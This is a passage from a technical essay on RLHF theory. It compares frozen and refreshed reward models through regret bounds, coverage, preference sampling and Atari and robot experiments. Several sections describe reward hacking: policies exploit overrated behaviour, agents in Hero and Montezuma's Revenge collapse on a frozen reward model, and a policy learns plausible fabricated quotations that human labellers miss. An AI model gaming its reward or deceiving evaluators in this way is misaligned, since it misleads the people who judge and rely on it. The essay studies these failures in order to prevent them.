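The bound has to hold for every problem and every way the samples might shift, so it can be very far from what happens on a particular problem. In the example with two types of response, an unrestricted optimiser writes only the overrated type B in the first round and loses 0.5. Half of the new labels then show that type B earns nothing. If retraining corrects the score, the second policy writes type A and loses nothing after that. The average loss over ten rounds is then 0.05, whereas with a frozen reward model the loss would have been 0.5 in every round.

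Suppose the reward model has a thousand separate flaws of this kind, and correcting one has no effect on the others. The policy can exploit a different flaw in each round, so the average loss stays at 0.5 for a thousand rounds. How quickly regret falls therefore depends heavily on how corrections generalise. If labels on a few invented quotations about history also lower the scores of invented quotations about medicine, one round might fix hundreds of flaws.

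The original DAgger experiments needed far fewer rounds than their theory required. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart around a floating track in a racing game, with about a thousand steering decisions per lap. In the theorem, the number of rounds needed grows with the number of decisions, yet the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. The training labels were an expert's steering angles and the controller was linear, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models.

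A developer also doesn't need a theoretical value for γ_N. In each round, they can estimate ℓ_n by measuring the current reward model's error on that round's labels before retraining. Multiplying the average of these estimates by 2CT gives a bound on the average loss from reward error, apart from sampling error. If the measured errors in the worked example average 0.002, the bound is 2, regardless of the number of rounds. Someone still has to supply a value for C, so the measurements alone aren't a complete certificate.

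### Which policy should the developer keep?

The bound limits the average loss over all rounds, so at least one round's policy does no worse than that limit. It does not guarantee this for the last policy, which most developers would want to use. For example, the average loss over a hundred rounds would be 2 if ninety-eight policies were perfect and two, including the last, each had the maximum loss of 100.

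Ross and Bagnell's guarantee holds if the developer either tests every policy and uses the one with the best true performance, or keeps them all and picks one at random at the start of each episode. Picking at random achieves the average loss by definition, but keeping and serving many versions of a large language model would be awkward. They note that the last policy often performs as well as the best one because it is trained on the most data. They can guarantee this only if the policies' state distributions settle into a small region, which the algorithm does not ensure.

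Each round of training can start from the previous policy instead of from scratch. If the reward model changes only slightly between rounds, a few more steps may be enough. The bound requires only that the optimisation error is small on average.

### From exact rewards to comparisons

People usually compare responses instead of assigning rewards, so the scores for each prompt again contain an unknown constant. Pairs remove it, as in Song and colleagues' proof. For each prompt, take one response from ν and one from π_n, and let the error be the difference between the learned and true gaps in score. Changing the first response from exploration to the comparator costs a factor of C, and the second response already comes from the right policy. When each response gets a single score, the average loss is therefore at most

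ō + C(ε + γ_N),

with ε and γ_N now measuring errors in score gaps. This matches the exact-reward case in needing no density ratio for the learned policy.

However, comparisons are less informative than exact rewards. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and both true and learned scores lie between −1 and 1, the average error in a score gap is at most about 6.7 times the square root of the excess log loss. This excess is the amount by which the reward model's log loss exceeds that of the true reward. For this bound to guarantee an average error of at most 0.001, the excess must be no more than about 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats per comparison. Ordinary variation between raters' choices would make such a small difference very hard to measure.

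Several recent results give rates for preference learning with a refreshed reward model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a procedure that collects one comparison per round between two responses from the current policy, then refits the reward model with a regularised log loss. Total regret after N rounds grows roughly as √N, so average regret per round falls roughly as 1/√N, as in the table.

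*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a much stronger result under stricter conditions. A greedy learner fits a reward model to the comparisons so far and optimises against it without an exploration bonus. Its total regret stays below a fixed limit for any number of rounds, so its average regret over N rounds falls at least as fast as 1/N. In the case that Chen and colleagues construct, a learner gets stuck in a region where new samples reveal nothing about its mistake. The greedy learner avoids this because a KL penalty with bounded rewards prevents any response from becoming more than a fixed factor rarer than it was under the reference policy, so evidence about every response keeps arriving.

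For rewards between −1 and 1 and a penalty of β = 0.05, that factor is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The theorem's assumption could therefore hold even if a response became so rare that the learner would never sample it in practice. A fixed limit on total regret is encouraging, but it could be too high to matter for a realistic number of rounds.

Good exploration data can reduce the number of rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of d features, and combines samples from the latest policy with samples from a fixed distribution computed before training. The fixed samples make the first reward estimate good enough to produce a policy with good coverage, meaning that its responses are informative about the best policy's. Comparisons on that policy's responses then make the second estimate accurate where it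 matters. An earlier method needed a number of rounds at least roughly proportional to d and had to recompute its exploration policy after each one. The result assumes that the features can represent the true reward, but it shows that the number of rounds in a worst-case regret bound may be a poor guide to how many a well-designed procedure needs.

### The helicopter precedent

The protocol comes from the same 2012 paper that analysed Batch, the method of learning a helicopter's dynamics from a fixed dataset. Ross and Bagnell proposed an iterative version that repeatedly fits a dynamics model, computes a controller for it, and collects new data, half from running the controller and half from ν. With their J for total cost, the best controller in the sequence satisfies

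J(π̂) ≤ J(π_c) + ε̄_oc + c_{π_c} · H · (ε̄_mdl + ε̄_rgt).

ε̄_oc is the average optimisation error, ε̄_mdl is the prediction error of the best dynamics model in hindsight, and ε̄_rgt is the average regret. The bound for Batch contained density ratios for both the comparator and the learned controller, but only the comparator's ratio, c_{π_c}, remains here. The factor H still grows with the square of the effective horizon, so refreshing a dynamics model removes the mismatch between training and use without making the bound linear. Reward errors don't compound in this way, so for a reward model removing the mismatch is enough.

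The helicopter simulator has a 21-dimensional state and 4 control inputs. For hovering, each method collected 100 samples per round, for 50 rounds without a control delay and 100 rounds with one. Unlike Batch, the iterative method learned to hover well from all three sources of exploration data, and it learned faster. It eventually did better than the expert controller that supplied some of the data. The expert relied on a linear approximation of the dynamics around a perfect hover, which was less accurate in the states that noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter into. The iterative method instead fitted its linear model to the states its own controllers visited.

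A second task, the nose-in funnel, required four full circles around an axis with the nose pointing inwards. Over 100 rounds of 500 samples each, the iterative method again performed well and beat Batch with every source of exploration data. All these results are averages over 20 repetitions.

The experiments also included an earlier iterative method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which used expert data only in the first round. In both tasks, it improved for a while and then plateaued. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to a lack of exploration. As expert data become a smaller share of the collection, a model can fit the current controller's states slightly better by getting the expert's states wrong, so the method can miss better ways to fly. This is a practical reason to doubt that refreshing the reward model only on the policy's own samples would give the same protection.

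Assuming good optimisation and exploration data, their general guarantee is that either some controller in the sequence is good or no model in the class fits the pooled data well. In the second case, the developer can see the high error and try a richer class. Batch can produce a bad controller even when its training error is low, so the developer may get no such warning.

### Refreshing a learned reward

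Ross and Bagnell refreshed only the dynamics model. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) extended this work to a learned reward. The agent plans by using a learned dynamics model to predict the states that would follow each action, and a reward model scores those states. If the dynamics model is flawed, some of the predicted states could never occur in the real environment, so even a reward function that is correct for every real state might score them incorrectly.

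The test case was Shooter, a small video game in which a ship fires at three targets. The agent loses 1 point per shot and gains 20 for hitting the centre of a target or 10 for hitting it elsewhere. The shape of the explosion shows which kind of hit it was. In one version of the experiment, the dynamics model predicted each pixel from a neighbourhood too small to get the explosions right. A hand-written reward function that checked for the correct explosions therefore often missed hits in the model's predictions, and the agent played badly.

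Talvitie's method runs the imagined and real games side by side with the same actions, and trains the reward model to predict the real reward from the imagined state. The model thus learns to give a malformed imagined explosion 20 points if the real shot hit the centre. In every round, the agent collects new examples using a mixture of its current plan and an exploration distribution, then updates both the dynamics model and the reward model. With this reward model and a dynamics model also trained on imagined states, the agent played about as well as it would have with perfect knowledge of the game. A reward model trained only on real states did much worse, so accuracy on the samples the planner used mattered more than accuracy on real ones.

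The accompanying theorem has the same structure as the derivation above. With a no-regret reward learner, the average policy's loss is at most

(4 / (1 − γ)) · C · (ε_R + γ_R) + planning error,

where γ without a subscript is the discount factor, ε_R is the error of the best reward model in hindsight, and γ_R is the reward learner's average regret. Again, the only density ratio belongs to the comparator. The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and unlimited samples in every round, and the imagined actions can't depend on the imagined states.

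If the error per step stays fixed and the imagined games are long, the bound can grow with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), rather than linearly, because ε_R is already a discounted sum of errors over an imagined game. The extra factor comes from the planner, which compares actions by their estimated future rewards, so errors along a whole imagined game affect every decision. The linear bound for refreshed reward models avoids this factor by assuming that the developer can optimise the whole policy against the learned reward, and by counting any failure to do so as optimisation error.

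Shooter was also a favourable setting for exploration. The exploration samples came from the optimal policy, so the comparator's ratio was about as small as it could be, and the game itself provided exact rewards.

### Adversarial imitation

In adversarial imitation learning, a developer can refresh the reward function without collecting new labels. The learner has a fixed set of expert demonstrations and can practise in the environment. Each round of training first finds a reward function that scores the expert's samples as far above the learner's as possible, then trains the learner to do well on it. The next round uses the learner's new samples to find a new reward function.

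Swamy and colleagues call this reward-moment matching in their 2021 paper on imitation, because the learner tries to match the expert's average score on every candidate reward function. If their average scores differ by at most ε per step on every candidate, and the true reward is one of the candidates, then the learner's total true reward is within εT of the expert's. This linear bound requires no density ratio, because every comparison already uses the learner's own samples. The paper also constructs a problem in which the loss grows in proportion to εT, so no better general rate is possible.

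For small finite problems with an unrestricted set of policies, they prove that a no-regret learner can find a solution of this kind in a number of rounds polynomial in T and 1/ε. One version runs the no-regret algorithm on the reward function and fully optimises the policy in each round, much as in the protocol for refreshed reward models. The policy's objective includes a bonus for randomness, which lets the learner recover a single good policy instead of an average over rounds.

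Their practical algorithm, AdRIL, updates its reward function each round. In its simplest form, every state-action pair in the expert's data earns 1 point. After k rounds, pairs from the learner's earlier attempts get a penalty proportional to 1/k unless they match the expert's, and all other pairs score 0. An older method, SQIL, is nearly the same but never updates its reward function. Swamy and colleagues point out that this removes the guarantee and makes early stopping necessary. On simulated robot tasks, SQIL's performance collapsed during training while AdRIL's did not. This is a small-scale comparison between a frozen and a refreshed reward, although the two algorithms differ in other details.

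The linear bound requires solving a harder optimisation problem. If each of 100 decisions has two options and every sequence of choices leads to a different state, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sequences to search. Imitating the expert one state at a time involves only 200 options in total. The same difficulty can arise when optimising against a reward model, where it would appear in ō.

Keeping ε constant can also become harder as the task gets longer. When even the expert can't recover from a mistake, the loss stays linear in T only if the learner's mistakes become rarer in proportion to 1/T. On the cliff road, a car that drives twice as far must be half as likely to go over the edge at any moment.

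Adversarial imitation doesn't need new labels because its reward function only has to tell the learner's samples from the expert's, not estimate how good they are, and the developer already knows which samples are which. Suppose an expert puts a joke in 20 per cent of summaries. If the learner does so in 60 per cent, the reward function that best separates the two penalises jokes. If the learner then overcorrects to 5 per cent, the next reward function may reward them. Both reward functions are useful for training, even though readers' opinion of jokes hasn't changed.

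A reward model for human preferences has to value the joke correctly. Knowing that the policy wrote a summary doesn't tell the developer whether it is better or worse than an earlier one, so each refresh needs new judgements from people. But training on preferences can aim for a policy that does better than any demonstration. An imitation reward might penalise a summary that readers prefer to the expert's, because the improvement makes it easier to distinguish from the expert's work.

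## When do the conditions for that bound fail?

The linear bound for a refreshed reward model depends on four conditions:

1. The exploration data include responses like the ones a good policy would write.
2. The new comparisons expose the reward model's mistakes.
3. A single reward model can fit the pooled data from every round, and retraining finds it quickly enough.
4. The people who label the comparisons are right.

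Each condition can fail when people compare a language model's outputs. A developer who tracks the reward model's error on new labels would notice some of these failures and miss others.

### Good responses that nobody samples

Suppose the two-type example again includes an underrated third type, G. Type G has a true reward of 1, a learned reward of 0 and the same starting probability as type B. At β = 0.05, the policy that maximises the penalised learned reward writes type B about 96 per cent of the time and type G about twice in a billion responses. People comparing pairs of that policy's responses would see type G roughly once in 250 million comparisons.

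Their comparisons could still show that type B is worthless. But once retraining lowers type B's learned reward to 0, the policy switches to type A, and type G makes up only about 5 in 100 million responses. The reward model is now accurate on nearly everything the policy writes, and the true reward stays at 0.5. The new labels give the developer no evidence that a different policy could earn twice as much.

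Exploration data can prevent this. One reference response in a thousand is of type G, so people will eventually compare some. But the rarity still loosens the bound through C, the comparator's density ratio. A comparator that always writes type G is a thousand times more likely to write it than the reference policy is, so C is 1,000. With one score per response, the loss from the reward model's errors can then be as high as 1,000(ε + γ_N), and guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires ε + γ_N to be 0.0001 or less. If half of the exploration responses were of type G, perhaps because an expert wrote them, C would be 2.

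Song and colleagues distinguish two stronger kinds of coverage. Under global coverage, no policy can have a large density ratio to the reference policy. Under local coverage, this limit applies only to policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, because it can assign probability to responses that the reference policy never produces. In their example, DPO gives slightly too little probability to the only two responses in the data, and the rest goes to a third response that nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a frozen, bounded reward model needs only local coverage. They conjecture that coverage of the best policy alone is not enough for this method. It is enough if the reward model is refreshed, because labels on the learned policy's own samples remove the other density ratio, but somebody still has to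 supply the good responses.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, examine what happens if nobody does. They call exploration passive when a developer draws both responses from the current policy and does nothing to encourage variety. Their main example is an online version of DPO, which adds one labelled pair per round and refits the policy to all the pairs so far. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a problem with just two possible responses. With constant probability, every policy stays at least 1/8 below the best penalised reward for

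½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds. The reference policy in this construction rarely writes the better response.

An example shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose β = 0.01 and the reference policy writes the better of two responses with probability e^(−12.5), about once in 270,000. Always writing it would incur a penalty of only 0.01 × 12.5 = 0.125, which a reward advantage of, say, 0.5 would outweigh. But 134,000 rounds produce 268,000 samples, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is the better response. Until it appears, every pair consists of two copies of the other response, so the policy learns nothing from the labels.

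Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, makes two changes. It pairs each response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and it adds a term to the training loss that lowers the probability of the reference responses collected so far. In DPO, a policy's probabilities imply a reward for every response, so the extra term biases the implied rewards in favour of less familiar responses. The policy gets more reward if those responses are good, and the next comparisons help correct the bias if they aren't.

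The number of comparisons XPO needs to come within ε of the best penalised reward is roughly proportional to the coverability of the candidate policies divided by ε². Coverability is the largest density ratio of any candidate policy to the best possible exploration distribution. In the two-response problem it is at most 2, however rarely the reference policy writes the better response, because sampling each response half the time covers every policy. With free text it could be very large, because different policies may favour different responses. The training objective is also non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to solve as β shrinks. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched DPO variants with passive or heuristic exploration while using significantly less preference data.

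### When greedy sampling is enough

Two later papers prove that a learner can do well without any exploration bonus, which seems to contradict the bound. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a greedy learner, which fits a model to the comparisons so far and optimises against it as if it were correct. Each round compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Total regret after N rounds grows only as log N.

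The reason is again the KL penalty, which keeps the probability of every response within a fixed factor of its probability under the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that factor is e^(1/β).

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, turn this into a sharper result. With |𝓡| candidate reward models, they bound total regret by something of the order of

(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log N · log(|𝓡|N/δ),

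with probability at least 1 − δ. The order is the same whether the learner observes rewards or Bradley-Terry comparisons. For observed rewards, the proof has three steps:

1. The loss in any round is at most 1/β times the reward model's mean squared error on samples from a policy somewhere between the current one and the best one.
2. Any two policies that the penalty allows differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β) on any response. The error in step 1 is therefore at most e^(2/β) times the error on samples from any earlier round.
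3. The reward model that best fits the data has a total squared error, summed over all earlier rounds, that grows only logarithmically. Its error on new samples after n rounds therefore falls roughly as 1/n, and adding up 1/n over N rounds gives log N.

The greedy and passive results are compatible because e^(2/β) is so large when the penalty is weak:

| β | Rounds for which passive sampling can fail | Factor e^(2/β) in the greedy bound |
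|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theorem does not apply | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |

At β = 0.05, the greedy bound on the loss in a single round doesn't drop below 1 until after 10²⁰ rounds, so the logarithmic regret guarantee is correct but has no practical use. Xie and colleagues' result is hardly more informative at this setting, since it guarantees trouble for only six rounds. So neither theorem settles how well greedy sampling explores under the penalties that developers commonly use.

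For learners with an exploration bonus, the usual guarantee replaces e^(2/β) · log N with the eluder dimension. This measures how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier prompts and responses can still mispredict the reward for a new one, and it can be large for a rich class of reward models. Wang and colleagues conclude that greedy sampling has a better guarantee than the bonus when the penalty is strong, and a worse one when it is weak. They saw the same pattern in a toy problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but the learner with the bonus overtook it as the penalty weakened.

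In simulations with six responses and β = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling and the bonus performed about equally, with slightly lower regret for the bonus. This value of β is a strong penalty, a setting in which Wang and colleagues found that greedy sampling performed much better. Such small simulations can illustrate a theorem, but they are a poor guide to language models when their results conflict.

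A strong penalty also lowers the standard that the learner is judged against. These theorems measure regret against the best policy under the KL penalty, and *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) points out that logarithmic regret on this measure might not be optimal on the ordinary one. Suppose that, in the example with type G, the learner discovers the true reward of every response. At β = 0.2, the best penalised policy writes type G only 1.2 per cent of the time and has an average reward of about 0.506. A learner that finds this policy has no regret on the penalised measure, although always writing type G would give a reward of 1. At β = 0.05, the best penalised policy writes type G 96 per cent of the time, but the greedy guarantee is useless at that value.

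*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* avoids this problem by judging only the response that the reward model ranks highest and ignoring what the randomised policy writes. Its fixed limit on total regret holds only if the best response beats every alternative by some minimum margin under every candidate reward model. Responses often have near-equivalents, such as two summaries that differ by a comma, so the condition makes sense only if these count as the same response. The paper describes the margin as a difference that users would notice.

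The same paper proves that the expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, even when they all come from the reference policy with no refreshing. Wu and colleagues likewise show that a fixed dataset is enough, and that the number of comparisons needed for a penalised loss of ε grows as 1/ε. So the theorems that suggest greedy refreshing is safe also suggest that refreshing is unnecessary if there is enough data. Both conclusions assume that one of the candidate reward models is exactly right, but a large part of the case for refreshing was that none of them may be.

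### What a pair of responses can reveal

Even when a bad response is common, comparisons may provide little information about it. In the example with types A and B, people can discover that type B is overrated only from mixed pairs, which contain one response of each type. If both responses come from the policy and a share p of its output is type B, the share of mixed pairs is 2p(1 − p). If one response comes from the reference policy, which rarely produces type B, the share is close to p.

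| β | Type B in the policy's output | Mixed pairs, both from the policy | Mixed pairs, one from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 22.5% | 13.0% |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 8.3% | 95.6% |
| 0.02 | Nearly 100% | 1 in 36 million | 99.9% |

Drawing both responses from the policy works better while type B is rare, giving nearly twice as many mixed pairs. But once type B dominates, this method produces very few mixed pairs, just when the developer most needs them. At β = 0.02 there are almost none, so retraining would not correct the mistake and the policy would keep producing type B.

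Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer type A in 62 per cent of mixed pairs, while the faulty reward model predicts 38 per cent. Each mixed pair therefore provides about 0.12 nats of evidence against the reward model on average, so it takes about 56 mixed pairs to make the correct scores a thousand times as likely as the faulty ones. At β = 0.05, collecting that many takes about 680 comparisons if both responses come from the policy, and about 59 if one comes from the reference policy.

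This difficulty comes from using comparisons instead of ratings. Someone rating a single type B response would call it worthless, but someone comparing two can only say which is less bad. The reward model might still learn something from that comparison about differences within type B.

Xie and colleagues warn more generally that when β is small, drawing both responses from the current policy can cause the learner to explore too little, even if the reference policy covers good responses well. This is why XPO draws one of them from the reference policy. Practice often differs. In Wolf and colleagues' study of repeated retraining, for example, both responses in every new pair come from the latest policy.

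Pairing with the reference policy becomes less useful as the policy improves. If the policy's responses score 4 points higher than the reference policy's, people will prefer them 98 per cent of the time, and each comparison will provide about a fourteenth as much information about the exact gap as a comparison between equally scored responses. Such comparisons also don't show which of two good responses is better. Xie and colleagues prove that their guarantee extends to other choices for the second response, including one from a randomly chosen earlier policy. A developer could therefore keep some variety in the pairs without always using the weakest model. The developer could also combine methods, although this would leave fewer labels for each.

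### One reward model for many policies

The error of the best single reward model in hindsight, ε, can rise as refreshing adds responses from more policies to the pool.

In the earlier summary example, the true reward peaks at 20 words, but the reward model can only give a fixed number of points per word. If people compare a 9-word summary with an 11-word one, the longer one is better by 0.4, and a reward model that gives 0.2 points per word matches this difference exactly. But if the policy moves to summaries of around 30 words, a 31-word summary is worse than a 29-word one by 0.4.

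If the pooled data contain equal numbers of these two comparisons, every rate between −0.2 and 0.2 points per word has an average error of 0.4. The lowest available error has therefore risen from 0 to 0.4, even with unlimited perfect labels, and more rounds won't reduce it. The bound is still linear in the length of the task, but with a much larger constant.

The developer can at least see the high error and try a richer class of reward models, as Ross and Bagnell advise for dynamics models. A large network could easily learn the curve in this example. It may do worse when raters disagree about what makes a summary good, or when its input doesn't reveal a flaw. For instance, no reward model can determine whether a summary is faithful to a document that isn't in its input.

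Another possible reply is to train the reward model only on comparisons from the latest policy. Wolf and colleagues list this as one of three options, along with pooling all the data and drawing a sample from each round. In the summary example, it could work very well. No single points-per-word rate would lead the policy to the best length, 20 words, from both sides. With retraining, comparisons around 10 words push the policy towards longer summaries and comparisons around 30 words push it back, so it settles near 20 words if each update is small.

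But if each round of optimisation is large, the same method can make the policy alternate between 10 words and 30 forever. The no-regret argument doesn't cover this case either, because it depends on learning from all the earlier rounds. If the reward model no longer penalises the first policy's mistakes, the policy can also repeat them.

### Learning from samples that target the learner's mistakes

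Even if some reward model fits the pooled data well, the developer has to find it in time. In ordinary supervised learning, a model that has made few mistakes on past data will probably make few on new data, because both come from the same distribution. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the reward model, so the next samples may be the ones the reward model gets wrong.

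Suppose readers like a story only up to a certain number of words, and the developer knows only that this cutoff is one of 1,024 possibilities. If story lengths come from a fixed distribution, a learner with n labelled stories can choose any cutoff that agrees with them, and its error rate on new stories will be on the order of 1/n. If each new story instead has a length the learner will misjudge, even a learner that always guesses the middle of the remaining range may be wrong ten times in a row, or about twenty times with a million possible cutoffs. If the cutoff could be any real number, there would be no limit on the number of mistakes, but the error rate under a fixed distribution would still fall as 1/n.

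A no-regret learner handles this as well as any learner can, but Ross and Bagnell rely on convex losses to obtain one. A loss is convex if the average of two models never does worse than the average of their losses, and for such losses gradient descent and similar methods are known to be no-regret. The following example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Leave the exploration samples aside, and suppose a developer can choose only between two reward models:

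- Model 1 overrates jokes by 1 and scores everything else correctly.
- Model 2 overrates flattery by 1 and scores everything else correctly.

The developer starts with model 1, and the policy fills its responses with jokes. On the new labels, model 1 has an error of 1 and model 2 has none, so the developer switches to model 2. The policy then turns to flattery, and the two models are tied. If the developer breaks ties in favour of model 1, the cycle repeats for as long as the developer keeps collecting labels. The model in use has an error of 1 in every round, while keeping either model throughout would have given an average error of 0.5 on the same samples, so the regret stays at 0.5.

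Averaging the two models' scores would help, but choosing a model at random wouldn't, because the developer optimises the policy after making the choice. The combined model overrates both jokes and flattery by 0.5, so its error is 0.5 whichever one the policy favours. If the policy favours each equally often, either single model would also have averaged 0.5, so the regret is zero. If it favours jokes more often, the developer can give model 2 more weight, which makes flattery more overrated than jokes, and so a better target for the policy.

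A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, and averaging the weights of two networks is not the same as averaging their scores. The standard no-regret theorems therefore don't apply to retraining a large reward model. Wolf and colleagues also ran four rounds, which is too few for the worst-case regret term to become small even in the convex case.

Retraining could still work much better than the theory guarantees. A large network has more than two models to choose from, and could learn from the pooled labels that both jokes and flattery are overrated. Training also changes the policy gradually, and only through responses it already writes, rather than searching for the reward model's worst mistake as an adversary in a theorem does. But without a no-regret theorem, the developer has to rely on the errors measured so far, and a low error in the first four rounds doesn't guarantee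 a low error in the fifth.

### When the labels are wrong

Every guarantee so far assumes the labels are correct apart from random variation in people's choices, which averages out as labels accumulate. When most people make the same mistake about a kind of response, collecting more labels doesn't remove it, and the reward model learns it during retraining.

The three-way split of the loss shows what is left over. Write H(π) for the average reward that human labellers would assign to a policy's responses, and V(π) for the true reward as before. Then

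V(π_c) − V(π̂) = [V(π_c) − H(π_c)] + [H(π_c) − H(π̂)] + [H(π̂) − V(π̂)].

Refreshing the reward model bounds only the middle bracket. The last bracket is positive when people overrate what the learned policy writes. In the split for a frozen reward model, the last bracket was the reward model's error on the policy's own samples, so the shift may now have moved again, from the reward model to the people judging.

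Suppose that an honest answer has a true reward of 0.5, which readers judge correctly. An answer with an invented quotation has a true reward of 0, but readers who miss the invention give it 1. Nine in ten of the reference policy's invented quotations are crude, and the rest are plausible. Readers spot 90 per cent of the crude ones but only 30 per cent of the plausible ones, so a developer who tests them on the reference policy's answers finds that they catch 84 per cent of invented quotations.

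The readers' average score is then 0.1 for an answer with a crude invention, 0.5 for an honest answer and 0.7 for one with a plausible invention. A policy that fully optimises a perfect model of these readers will write only plausible inventions. The readers then catch 30 per cent of inventions instead of 84 per cent, although no reader has become worse at the job. Because the reward model's measured error is zero, the test that detects the other failures does not detect this one.

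These percentages are invented to show how the failure could happen. They don't show how common it is, and experiments with simulated labellers can't measure that either. In the study by Wolf and colleagues, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters both labels the comparisons and provides the score that defines success, so the labels are right by definition. This sensibly isolates the learned reward model's error, but a good result would show only that refreshing works when the labeller can be trusted.

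The best reply is that labellers can be given help. Xie and colleagues note that it is often much easier to verify a proof or a program than to produce one, and the same can be true of a quotation if the reader has a tool that searches for the source. In the example, a moderate improvement in judging can completely change the policy's behaviour. If help raises the share of plausible inventions that readers catch from 30 per cent to anything above 50, the average score for such answers drops below 0.5 and an honest answer becomes the better choice.

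However, the help has to work on what the current policy writes. A tool that detects invented quotations won't catch a genuine quotation that misrepresents its source, and a policy that is no longer rewarded for inventing quotations may shift to misusing genuine ones. If the help comes from a language model, its judgements are another learned function that optimisation can exploit.

Developers can test for this by having experts check a random sample of the current policy's answers, slowly and with access to the sources, and comparing their verdicts with the ordinary labels. If 200 of the sampled answers contain inventions and the ordinary labellers caught about 30 per cent of them, the estimate has a standard error of about three percentage points, enough to distinguish 30 per cent from 84. The check has to be repeated as the policy changes, and it only works if the experts can find the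 truth given enough time. For a long research report or a large piece of software, checking might take longer than writing it did.

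## What happens in experiments when reward models are frozen or refreshed?

Researchers have compared frozen and refreshed reward models since at least 2017, first with video games and simulated robots and later with language models. Refreshing has usually helped, but some comparisons also gave the refreshed reward model more data. In addition, a reward model that works well for the policy it was trained alongside can fail when it is used to train a new policy.

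### When every label comes from the start of training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. While an agent was learning, people compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the researchers kept retraining the reward model on these comparisons. The first clips came from an untrained policy. After that, the number of new comparisons per training step roughly halved each time the total number of steps doubled.

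To test whether the later comparisons mattered, Christiano and colleagues also ran a version that collected every comparison at the start. A program with access to the true score provided the labels, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game. This version performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. An untrained Pong player loses many points and wins few, so the reward model probably learned more about losing than about winning from the early clips.

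Both versions had the same number of labels, so the difference came from when the labels were collected. But a random Pong player differs from a competent one much more than π_ref differs from the policy that reinforcement learning produces from it, so freezing the reward model may do less damage to a language model.

### Training a new policy on a finished reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games and retrained the reward model as each agent learned. In the schedule with the most labels, a program supplied 500 at the start and 6,300 more during training. They then froze the final reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

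The new agent started with a reward model trained on all 6,800 labels, while the original agent had started with one trained on only the first few hundred. Yet the new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, it found behaviour that the reward model overrated, and its learned reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed. Refreshed runs sometimes showed the same pattern temporarily, but new labels could lower the learned reward for this behaviour once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

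The frozen reward model had already guided one agent to a good score, so its worst errors must have been about behaviour that the first agent had avoided or abandoned. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this more closely in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the agent that learns alongside the reward model the sampler, and a new agent trained on the finished reward model a relearner.

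One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they produced ten reward models and trained five relearners on each. Samplers that trained longer earned a higher true reward, but the relearners trained on their reward models earned a lower one.

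The difference may come from the clips sent to the labeller. With 8 million steps, the sampler improved so much between rounds that nearly all the clips showed good running. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from bad running to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the 8-million-step reward models overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to an untrained policy. They saw no significant effect of this kind in a small task with a finite set of states.

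A refreshed reward model may therefore be accurate only near the policies it was trained alongside. The linear bound for refreshed reward models doesn't rule this out, because it limits the average loss of the policies in the sequence and does not cover a new policy that starts elsewhere. This could affect a developer who reuses the reward model to train a larger policy, or who restarts the policy from π_ref in every round, but not one who keeps the policy and discards the reward model.

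In a second task, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms connected by a doorway. Samplers spent most of their time in the right room, so the reward model had few labels from the left room and sometimes gave parts of it very high scores. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five reward models' scores, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging had little effect on the samplers, so testing only them would not have shown its benefit.

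### Fresher comparisons or more comparisons?

Refreshing a reward model usually makes its training data both newer and larger. In Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), for instance, reward-model accuracy rose as the developers added each week's comparisons, and it had not levelled off by the end. This doesn't show how much of the gain came from newer responses and how much from more data.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of comparisons between very good responses. To get more, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policy, then used these comparisons to refresh the reward model. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected data from several versions of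 the policy at once.

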